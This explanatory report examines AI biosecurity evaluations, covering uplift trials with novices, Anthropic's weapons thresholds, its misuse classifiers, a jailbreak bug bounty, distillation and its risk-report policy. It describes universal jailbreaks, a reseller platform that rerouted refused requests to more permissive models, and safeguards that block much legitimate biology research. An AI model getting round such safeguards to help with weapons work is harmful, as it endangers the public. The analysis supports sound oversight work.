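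The trial is too small for those 7 points to mean much. Anthropic gives the Opus 4 score as 63%, plus or minus 13 points. That corresponds to an uplift of between 2 and 3 times, a range that includes the limit of 2.8.

Anthropic does not define the "plus or minus" in its account of the trial. If it is a 95% confidence interval, the range for the group's true average is the one just given. If it is the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores were spread, the true average for a group of eight to ten people would be somewhere between about 53% and 73%. If it is the standard error of the average, the range is far wider, from roughly 33% to 93%. The 70% mark lies inside all three ranges, so the missing definition does not change the conclusion. For Sonnet 4, at 42% plus or minus 11, the mark lies outside the range on all three readings.

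The control group's average score is also uncertain by 13 points, which changes the score needed to reach the limit of 2.8 times. The Opus 4 group would have passed the limit if the true control average were 20%, which would require a score of 56%, but would have needed 84% if it were 30%. An uplift ratio depends heavily on how badly people do without the model, and a group of eight to ten people gives only a rough estimate of that.

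Anthropic also set an upper threshold, judging that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Ho and Berg point out that 5 times a control score of 25% is 125%, which is impossible unless scores can exceed 100%, and that Anthropic never gave the range of possible scores. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would also require a score above 100%. Ho and Berg accept that Anthropic has to keep some details from attackers, but they doubt that the score range is one of them.

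Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 although the measured uplift of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The uplift result was too close to the limit, especially given the computer tasks and the red teamers' report. Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified, even though they found the tests weak evidence that a model could enable an amateur to develop a weapon.

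None of the plans was good enough to work, because every participant, including those with Opus 4, made at least one critical failure. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer such failures than the control group. It also cites a similar experiment from 2023, in which researchers found no significant difference between plans written with a language model and plans written with the internet alone. Models improved a great deal between the two experiments, which probably explains much of the change, though the two sets of graders may also have differed.

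Few other developers had published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and credits only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. Ho and Berg mention an earlier one by Meta for its Llama 3 model, so the comparison may have covered only recent models. In November 2026, Reflection, another AI developer, reported a small planning trial with novices in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The trial compared Reflection's Beam model with a competitor, Kimi K3, and the result was not statistically significant. Comparison with a rival helps to show how much a new model would add to the help already available, but it cannot show whether both models are dangerous.

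### Trials in a real laboratory

Planning trials don't test practical skill, the barrier that specialists argue about most. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people, some with Claude and the others with only the internet. It saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which left the model little room to help. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many suppose, but acknowledged that the work was fairly basic.

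It then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) appears to report this study, as both organisations funded the trial it describes. The funders advised on aspects of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

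Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus, without using a dangerous one. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

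The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, which 4 of 77 people in the AI group achieved (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). One person more or less would have made the groups almost equal, so the trial provides no evidence that the models made things worse and little evidence that they did not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work was much harder than they expected. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

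The researchers therefore looked at each task separately and at how far each person got. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner on average. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

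Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% interval runs from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a large benefit, and they put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered. It still suggests that an effect much larger than 2.6 times is unlikely for these models and users.

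A small benefit at each step could still matter, because an attacker has to succeed at all of them. If a model made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be almost three times as likely to succeed. The completion rates show no sign of such an effect, but there were too few successes to rule it out.

Experts had expected beginners to struggle to grow cells, because scientists usually learn the tacit knowledge involved, such as sterile technique and how healthy cells look, from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded, which supports Brent and McKelvey's argument that assessors rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. However, few people in either group completed the more advanced tasks, which is evidence against that argument.

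### Why the scores and the laboratory results differ

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect for work on a computer. Novices answered biology questions and did programming tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

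The researchers describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate. Both are large effects, but at 17% accuracy the novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

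| Trial | People | Work | Internet only | With AI | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | Written plan, up to two days | Average score 25% | Average score 63% | 2.53 times the score |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 in two cohorts | Biology questions and computer tasks | About 5% accuracy | Just over 17% accuracy | 4.16 times the odds |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work, eight weeks | 6.6% finished the central tasks | 5.2% finished the central tasks | 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task |

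It would be a mistake to rank the three uplift figures, because they measure different things. They differ partly because of how the results were scored. Deloitte's graders gave credit for the good parts of a plan, so a plan could score 63% and still contain an error that would ruin it. But a laboratory procedure that is 63% right usually produces nothing. Everyone in Anthropic's trial, with or without Claude, would have failed by the standard of Hong and colleagues' main outcome. When Hong and colleagues counted partial progress, as a rubric does, the people with AI did better.

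How much a model helps also depends on the kind of work. It can write much of a plan, but it cannot hold a pipette or see whether a user is doing so properly. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. The review similarly suggests, based on the two studies, that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

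Beginners also fail to use a model's full abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong answers in a genetics task, and the people using them lacked the knowledge to notice. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more time with a model may not solve the problem. An attacker with some training might do better, and so might a beginner whose model can check its own work.

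Test results can also depend on what information the control group already has. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI in one of their eight test sets, a long virology task. They think this is because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left nothing for a model to find. The result suggests that much of the uplift in written tests may come from finding and sorting information. That would still help an attacker, but less so where good instructions are easy to find.

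Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the study was designed to give novices ample time. The comparison is better evidence of the models' value than of what the novices had learned.

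A laboratory trial comes closest to an attacker's real situation, but it can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately, which made success easier than it would be for an attacker starting from nothing. But a determined attacker could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and might use AI more skilfully than participants who had four hours of training.

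The models in the trial are also out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and six months passed between the last session and publication. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, an interval about as long as the laboratory work alone. A developer therefore cannot run a trial like this before each release, but it could run one occasionally to learn how scores on faster tests relate to practical success. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but they were still at an early stage in November 2026.

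### Tests for novel weapons

Trials with beginners are of little use for assessing CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams of trained scientists. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against an earlier version of this threshold using computational biology tasks, further red teaming and questions about redesigning harmless organisms. The model did no better than its predecessor on the automated tests, and the red teamers thought it unlikely to help experts much with novel weapons.

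The decision was harder for later models. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift in making novel weapons, and rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty". It rated the risk from known weapons even lower, although it thought its models might already have reached CB-1. That rating was probably lower because ASL-3 protections were aimed at known weapons, while for novel ones the company listed only continued monitoring of its models' capabilities.

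Claude Mythos Preview, the next model, was the first that Anthropic assessed under version 3 of its policy. According to *Section 2*, part of an outside summary of the model's system card, Anthropic thought the model had likely crossed the CB-1 threshold. It did so well on many of the concrete tests that the company had to rely more on judgement.

For CB-2, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario and experts graded the plans. According to *CB Threat Models*, another page of the same summary, no participant produced a plan that the graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible enough to carry out. The model tended to favour complicated approaches over practical ones and was poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. A quiz testing knowledge would probably have missed these failures of judgement. Anthropic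 concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Anthropic reworded the threshold on 26 May 2026. Until then, a model met it if it could significantly help a capable team to make a novel weapon. Now the model has to be able to replace the scarce expertise that the team lacks. This seems harder to meet, because a model that made a team of good scientists much faster, without replacing any of them, might have met the old wording but would not clearly meet the new one.

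Anthropic did, however, lower the threshold for how severe the harm must be. Its February risk report was concerned with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, whereas the new wording covers consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The policy's only explanation is that the revision should "better track the threat model of concern". Testing whether a model can replace a particular kind of specialist gives graders something more definite to look for than the vague phrase "significantly help". The timing could still look convenient, because the company's models were approaching the old threshold.

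The new wording also makes the decision depend more on a small number of people, because leading specialists are the best qualified to judge whether a model could replace one of them.

Anthropic has continued to find its models below CB-2, including Claude Mythos 5.1. In September 2026, it again treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached for Claude Opus 5.5. A company can sometimes save work by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins by noting that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. That is a reasonable start, but a model that is no better overall could still be better at biology.

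### The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1

MCNAIR, the group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2 but objected to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Most of Anthropic's case rested on red teaming and other work by human experts, who found that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a sound sense of its own reliability. MCNAIR thinks there may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If one of the three had disagreed with the others, it would have been hard to tell whether the model or the expert was the cause.

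The reviewers want Anthropic to recruit more experts, and they want developers and outside groups to create new automated tests aimed at the main obstacles to a catastrophic attack or at tasks that stand in for them. They found no new automated test for CB-2 since the one Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Tests that need weeks of expert time may become impractical as models improve faster, and they do little to control the risk from a powerful model that a company is already using internally. These are good reasons to want automated tests as well, but such tests can't replace experts because nobody has yet found a way to measure strategic judgement with them.

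MCNAIR also suspects that Anthropic underestimated the model on that most recent automated test, in which humans and models design genetic sequences. The human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computer use and one million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A million tokens cost $50 at the price of a similar model. MCNAIR puts the pay of a suitable scientist at $150 to $250 an hour, so each human's time cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much. MCNAIR itself estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

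Equal spending may not be the right standard, because a well-funded attacker could give a model far more than any of these amounts. MCNAIR more usefully suggests that Anthropic publish how the score changes as the allowance grows. The present limit would be harmless if the score levelled off, but if the score kept rising, the published result would understate what an attacker could get.

The reviewers' most serious complaint is that, as far as they could tell from Anthropic's disclosures, the company did not ask anyone outside it to assess the model's chemical and biological abilities or check its conclusion. It had given outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other risks, such as a model acting on its own. MCNAIR worked only from public evidence, so its agreement shows that Anthropic's conclusion follows from what the company published, but not that the unpublished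 evidence supports it. MCNAIR would like an outside body to see all the evidence and publish its own view, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. Its policy does not require such a review for a CB-2 decision. The policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the company has heavily redacted the report and it covers a model that can automate AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, can request one in other cases.

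## How weapons-related misuse is blocked and detected

Anthropic treats its most capable models as able to give a novice significant help with known weapons, so it relies on safeguards to keep that help from people who would misuse it, including those whose requests look ordinary. For example, a pharmacology student might well ask Claude how scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from snake venom, and then which component of the venom lowers blood pressure. Someone who wants to use toxins to harm people might ask the same questions.

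### One question, step by step

Anthropic's usage policy applies first, but it doesn't prohibit questions about the history of a drug. The policy mainly gives the company grounds to close an account later.

The next safeguard is the model's training. Anthropic says in its February risk report that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, including those about chemical and biological weapons. Claude would probably still answer this particular question, though that is an inference. Training is also a weak barrier by itself. Anthropic acknowledges that widely known jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model so that it ignores its training) work on most of today's models unless a classifier also protects them.

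The classifier then checks the exchange as it happens. Anthropic trains it on a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow or block. When the classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic has said that educational and medical questions should get through, while toxicology and molecular design go to Opus 5. Fable 5 would therefore probably answer the first venom question but not a request to redesign the toxin. The second question, about the active component, falls between these cases, and nobody outside the company can say which model would answer it.

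Much less is public about how blocked requests reach human reviewers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat intelligence report for September, describes one case in which the classifier blocked a request, staff reviewed it, and their concern led to a wider investigation. The company doesn't say what share of blocked requests its staff read. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5's safeguards across all subjects triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. Even a much smaller share would presumably be more than analysts could read, so some automatic sorting probably comes first. In May 2025, Anthropic also listed among its safeguards "offline monitoring", in which slower and more accurate classifiers search past conversations. By February 2026 it had given this a lower priority because the results were not useful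 enough to act on.

If an enforcement analyst did see the venom question, they would presumably check the rest of the account and leave it alone if nothing else stood out. If they found something else concerning, the documented responses are to ban the account, warn other AI developers and share information with the authorities. Anthropic has not published its standard for referrals.

Models under Anthropic's lighter ASL-2 protections have only some of these layers. They rely on the usage policy, the training and a channel for reporting dangerous answers, because Anthropic believes these models could give an attacker little help.

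### Looking for holes in the barrier

Anthropic pays outsiders to try to defeat the classifiers. Its bug bounty runs through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and work on a monitored copy of the model, where they try to get useful answers to eight harmful biology questions. Software checks whether they have succeeded. The top payment is $45,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works across many questions, with smaller payments for lesser successes. On average, more than 100 people a month took part between May 2025 and February 2026.

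Anthropic emphasises universal jailbreaks because it thinks a novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. In 2025 the company predicted that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would exist on no more than one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. By February it knew of no such jailbreak. Participants and other testers had found some privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped. Most of these jailbreaks also seemed to make the model's answers worse, but the company had done only limited testing of this.

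A short lapse in safeguards matters little if an attacker needs steady help, but it matters more if one long session is enough to produce a usable plan. Anthropic admits it isn't confident about this. Its own planning trial is some evidence that even two days of access helps, though not enough to produce a workable plan.

Outside contractors search the less visible parts of the internet for jailbreaks that people are sharing or selling, and for leaked access keys, especially those of customers exempt from the classifiers. The search is partly a check on the bounty, because anyone who can sell a jailbreak for more than $45,000 has a reason not to report it to Anthropic. By February the contractors had found no universal jailbreaks in private forums, but the company concedes that they may not have got into the right ones.

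Government testers have had better access than bug bounty participants. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute direct access to its classifiers' scores. A tester who can see how close an attempt came to being blocked finds weaknesses faster than one who sees only whether it was blocked. This is probably the most thorough outside test of the classifiers, though the account of it is Anthropic's own.

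### Theft and copying

None of this helps if somebody steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without a classifier. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and allows only approved software on staff devices. These measures are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but the company says they are not enough against states with advanced hacking abilities or insiders who work with the systems that hold the weights.

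That gap is awkward because a state is the attacker best able to use a stolen model, while the novice described in CB-1 is very unlikely to steal one.

A competitor can also copy many of a model's abilities without taking the weights through distillation, which means training its own model on a huge number of the original's answers. Anthropic says it has disrupted unauthorised distillation campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February 2026, the largest of which collected more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. It also says that a model trained this way can acquire dangerous biological abilities even when few of the exchanges concern biology, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to distillation and gives no figures for the biological claim, but the claim is plausible because general reasoning helps with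 most tasks.

### Five cases from 2026

The September report also includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that Anthropic thinks could support the development of biological weapons. The company does not allege that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Work | Models | What the classifier did | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application for research, at a military institute, that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Not specified | Blocked the requests | Banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks behind them, told affected AI developers and governments |
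| Several weeks of planning and data analysis on how a bird virus adapts to mammals | Weakest class only | Kept the work off stronger models | Banned the user |
| Grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system | Opus 5 | Allowed it, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus | Banned the user |
| A catalogue of venom components, and software to design new ones | Not specified | Largely allowed it | Banned the account in May |
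| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Not specified | Largely allowed it | Banned the user in May |

None of the five cases involved Fable or the Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable. The third involved Opus 5, which came out only on 24 July, so it must date from the last weeks of the period. Claude also did the most in the least time in that case, drafting the whole application, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments, in about an hour.

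Anthropic counts the first two as successes for its classifiers, which is partly fair. In the second, it estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. In the first, the user had come through a platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The operator was back within days of the ban, and the platform began to send refused requests to more permissive models from other companies. The virus research continued, and Claude later helped to edit some of its results.

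The classifiers largely let the two toxin cases through by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these cases involved trained scientists working on new compounds. The venom case shows that a better classifier wouldn't solve the problem, because the grounds for concern lay outside any single request. The researcher had a stated medical purpose, including new painkillers, and could easily have asked the question that opened this section. But the project had state support, some of the molecules came from export-controlled toxins, and there were official concerns about that country's work on the same class of toxins.

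Anthropic says it closed the accounts in the two toxin cases because the users were in places it does not serve, so the bans are limited evidence of weapons-related misuse. A scientist doing the same research in a supported country might have kept the account. A broader search gives a better idea of what is usual. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

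Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and most of the scientific detail, partly to protect the scientists. For some of the other abuses in the same report, it published web domains and network addresses that security teams can look up, but it published none for the biological cases. The authorities and the AI developers that received its findings may be able to confirm some of them. Anthropic also had reasons to publicise the cases. It concludes that advanced biology capabilities should be sold only to vetted users, which it was preparing to do, and WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions that the company was planning to sell shares to the public. However, Anthropic also disclosed that a banned operator returned within days, which a company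 that wanted only to look good would be unlikely to volunteer.

Some of the coverage overstated the evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons, which Anthropic does not claim.

Anthropic believes no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform. It credits OpenAI and Google with public warnings about distillation but mentions no biological cases from either. At least one other developer probably has similar evidence, given where the refused requests went.

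### The cost to legitimate researchers

The same barriers also block biologists with no bad intentions, and Fable 5 is the clearest example. Anthropic had concluded that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, so it launched with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The company reasoned that a narrower classifier would take weeks or months longer to build, and that everyone else could use the model in the meantime.

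On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model in the company's own tests. If the new classifier is no worse at catching dangerous requests, at least that share of the requests the old one sent to the weaker model were diverted unnecessarily by Anthropic's later standard.

Professional researchers gained much less than that figure suggests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published a few weeks later, gives the same 85% for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Questions about life sciences research and development still went to the Opus models. A patient could now ask about a blood test, but Anthropic had said in August that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

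How much a researcher loses depends on how much worse the second model is. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for two versions of one underlying model: Fable 5.2, with the full safeguards, and Mythos 5.2, with looser ones. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a difference well within the margin of error Anthropic gave for an earlier round of the same test. The test also covers more than biology. In designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%.

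If the gap between the models is usually that small, a fallback does little to hinder a biologist, whether honest or dishonest. Protection would then come mainly from the Opus model's own classifiers. Two tests are not enough to settle this, and the gap may be wider for the tasks that worry Anthropic most.

OpenAI also acknowledges, in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Neither company has published how many scientists it turns away or what work they gave up as a result, so the evidence that safeguards hinder researchers comes mostly from the companies' own admissions. The first of the September cases adds a little evidence, because the platform's developers thought academic customers disliked the refusals enough to justify building a way to avoid them.

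Another question is who should set these limits. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the new rules for Fable 5, but it chose the experts and made the final decisions.

### Exemptions and trusted access

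The companies accommodate legitimate researchers mainly by loosening the safeguards for people they have checked. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the blocking classifiers and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. That company may therefore hold well over nine-tenths of the exemptions Anthropic counts, although 10,000 is the maximum, not the number in use. Some contractor traffic also ran without the classifiers by mistake, The Next Web reported.

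There are also the users of Claude Gov, a version for national security work, for whom Anthropic requires no classifiers and sets no limit on numbers beyond its own capacity. They need access to an isolated government network and a US Secret or Top Secret clearance, which millions of people hold. A clearance is good evidence that a government trusts someone, but it doesn't show what that person later asks the model. Anthropic says it does not currently monitor how these users use the model, so it depends almost entirely on the government's own controls.

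Anthropic tightened the commercial exemptions in November 2025. A large organisation, which could previously get an exemption for all its staff, must now name the employees who need one. The company also began asking whether an applicant's work could increase the risk of harm. Anthropic considers it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would obtain an exemption or steal the access key of someone who has one.

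Since then, both companies have set up more formal schemes. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by the release of Mythos 5.1 in September. At that stage only US organisations could use the model. OpenAI has several routes, the best known of which is for GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model it launched in April for selected business customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), these customers had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate research and keeping strong security controls. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier for organisations that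 want to do biology with the company's ordinary models.

| Scheme | What users get | Who qualifies | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | Vetted life scientists | For Mythos models, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | A specialised biology model | Eligible organisations worldwide, for approved users only | Health-related purpose, security and governance controls |
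| OpenAI, trusted access for biology research | OpenAI's ordinary models for biological work | Vetted organisations | Details of the organisation and its proposed uses |
| OpenAI, special access programme | A less restricted version of its services | Select institutions with service agreements | Biosafety and security controls, among other indicators |

The schemes look broadly similar. Both companies vet mainly through organisations, which can vouch for their staff and supervise their laboratories. This should suit a pharmaceutical company better than a scientist at a small or poorly funded institution. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* does describe a route for laboratories, but states that buying a subscription does not give access to the model.

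Vetting screens out novices very well, but it admits trained scientists with equipment and institutional support, the people CB-2 is about. Several of the scientists in the September cases worked in credible institutions on projects with a respectable purpose. Anthropic accepts that vetting is not enough, so it wants to keep records of what approved users do. Because many companies don't want a supplier to hold their confidential research, Anthropic is developing a system that runs automated checks on data kept in the customer's own storage. By default, the customer's staff would carry out any human review, so a suspicious scientist's employer would be the first to judge the case.

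## What Anthropic's risk reports disclose

Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's classifiers and who is exempt from them comes from the company's risk reports, since outsiders cannot observe either directly. Anthropic published the first report in February 2026 and the second in August. In the second, it corrected what it had written in the first about known chemical and biological weapons.

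### What the policy requires

Under Anthropic's current policy, a risk report describes the company's models and safeguards as they stood on a single "coverage date", no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every model that is open to the public on that date. It must also cover a model used only by Anthropic's staff if that model poses a much greater risk than earlier models did of working against the people in charge of it or of automating research. Other risks do not trigger this requirement, so if Anthropic built a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but otherwise unremarkable, it could use the model internally without having to describe it in a risk report.

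For each threat, Anthropic must explain how the harm might happen and discuss whether it meets the standard it recommends to the whole industry. For known weapons, that standard requires a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing it would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic must also report noteworthy lapses in its safeguards since the previous report, even temporary ones.

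Anthropic's specialists write the report, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

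Anthropic may redact the public version of a risk report to obey the law, protect trade secrets, keep dangerous information from attackers or preserve somebody's privacy. It aims to explain each redaction briefly but warns that many explanations will be very general. At least 200 employees must see the full text. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show the full text to all staff with regular clearance, but it decided some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change weakens a useful check, because employees who have read the full text can object if Anthropic redacts too much.

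Anthropic has strong rules for outside reviews but seldom has to offer a review under them, and a dangerous weapons capability never obliges it to. Since 29 April 2026 the trustees have been able to demand one. A reviewer receives the report with only legally required redactions and has 30 days to comment publicly on the reasoning, conclusions and redactions. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but are otherwise free to criticise. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and the trustees must approve them.

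Anthropic had tried out the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the danger of the company's models taking harmful actions on their own. The report came out with two reviews, one by other Anthropic staff and one by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It did not cover weapons.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to explain

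Until the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic was publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It can now go ahead with weaker safeguards if its leaders conclude that the benefits justify the risk, but it must publish their reasons. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

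Anthropic's main argument for the change was that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone. GovAI adds that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company won't follow. There is some evidence that the old pledge was less strict than it appeared. On 14 May 2025, the same month it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security half of those protections. They already excluded highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from the threats the company had to stop. The new version excluded any sophisticated insider, and any insider under a state's control. Anthropic reasoned that attackers were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft. That is plausible, but it means the company could keep its promise partly by changing what counted as adequate protection.

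Anthropic also came to think that a fixed list of controls was too rigid for abilities models do not yet have. It now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

Risk reports are harder for outsiders to check than the old policy's safeguard requirements. Under the old policy, an outsider could at least ask whether the required safeguards were in place on the day of a release. A reader of a risk report has to judge a long chain of reasoning with much less information than Anthropic has. The new policy's roadmap of safety goals does not replace those requirements, because Anthropic describes the goals as public targets and not as "hard commitments".

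In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regrets the loss of rules, agreed in advance, that require a developer to take a specific action if its model reaches a specific capability. He would like developers to honour a threshold even when crossing it looks harmless, because a company in a hurry to release a model will easily find reasons why the rule should not apply. He now expects Anthropic and its rivals to rewrite a threshold when crossing it looks harmless. But he also expects them to be careful with an obviously dangerous model even if it has not technically crossed a threshold, and he thinks their recent release decisions have been good.

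GovAI is concerned that other developers will use Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return. It thinks that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other developers react. Anthropic's two reports so far provide some evidence of how it is carrying out the change.

### The weapons sections of February 2026

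Anthropic's first report has separate sections on known and novel weapons. In the section on known weapons, the company notes that individuals and small groups sometimes attempt mass murder, and could kill far more people with a chemical or biological weapon. It argues that even a modest increase in this risk deserves high priority, because defences are hard to build and an attack might come without warning. To indicate the possible scale, it cites estimates that COVID-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars.

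Anthropic divided its models into two groups. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, represented the models with ASL-3 protections. Claude Sonnet 4 represented the weaker models with lighter protections, a group that also included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's main commercial products.

The planning trial and expert red teaming that Anthropic listed under Opus 4.6 had tested Opus 4, nine months earlier. Anthropic had already decided to give its strongest models ASL-3 protections, and another trial would not have changed that, so it no longer ran these expensive tests on them and kept the tests for weaker models that might not need the protections. This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it left readers with little idea of how much more help Opus 4.6 could give than Opus 4. That difference matters because a more capable model could do more harm if its safeguards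 failed.

The argument for a low rating differed between the two groups. Anthropic thought that the weaker models could give an attacker little help, so their safeguards hardly mattered. It assumed that Opus 4.6 might well help a novice, so everything depended on keeping novices away from that help. The argument therefore relied on several assumptions:

- Automated tests put each model in the right group.
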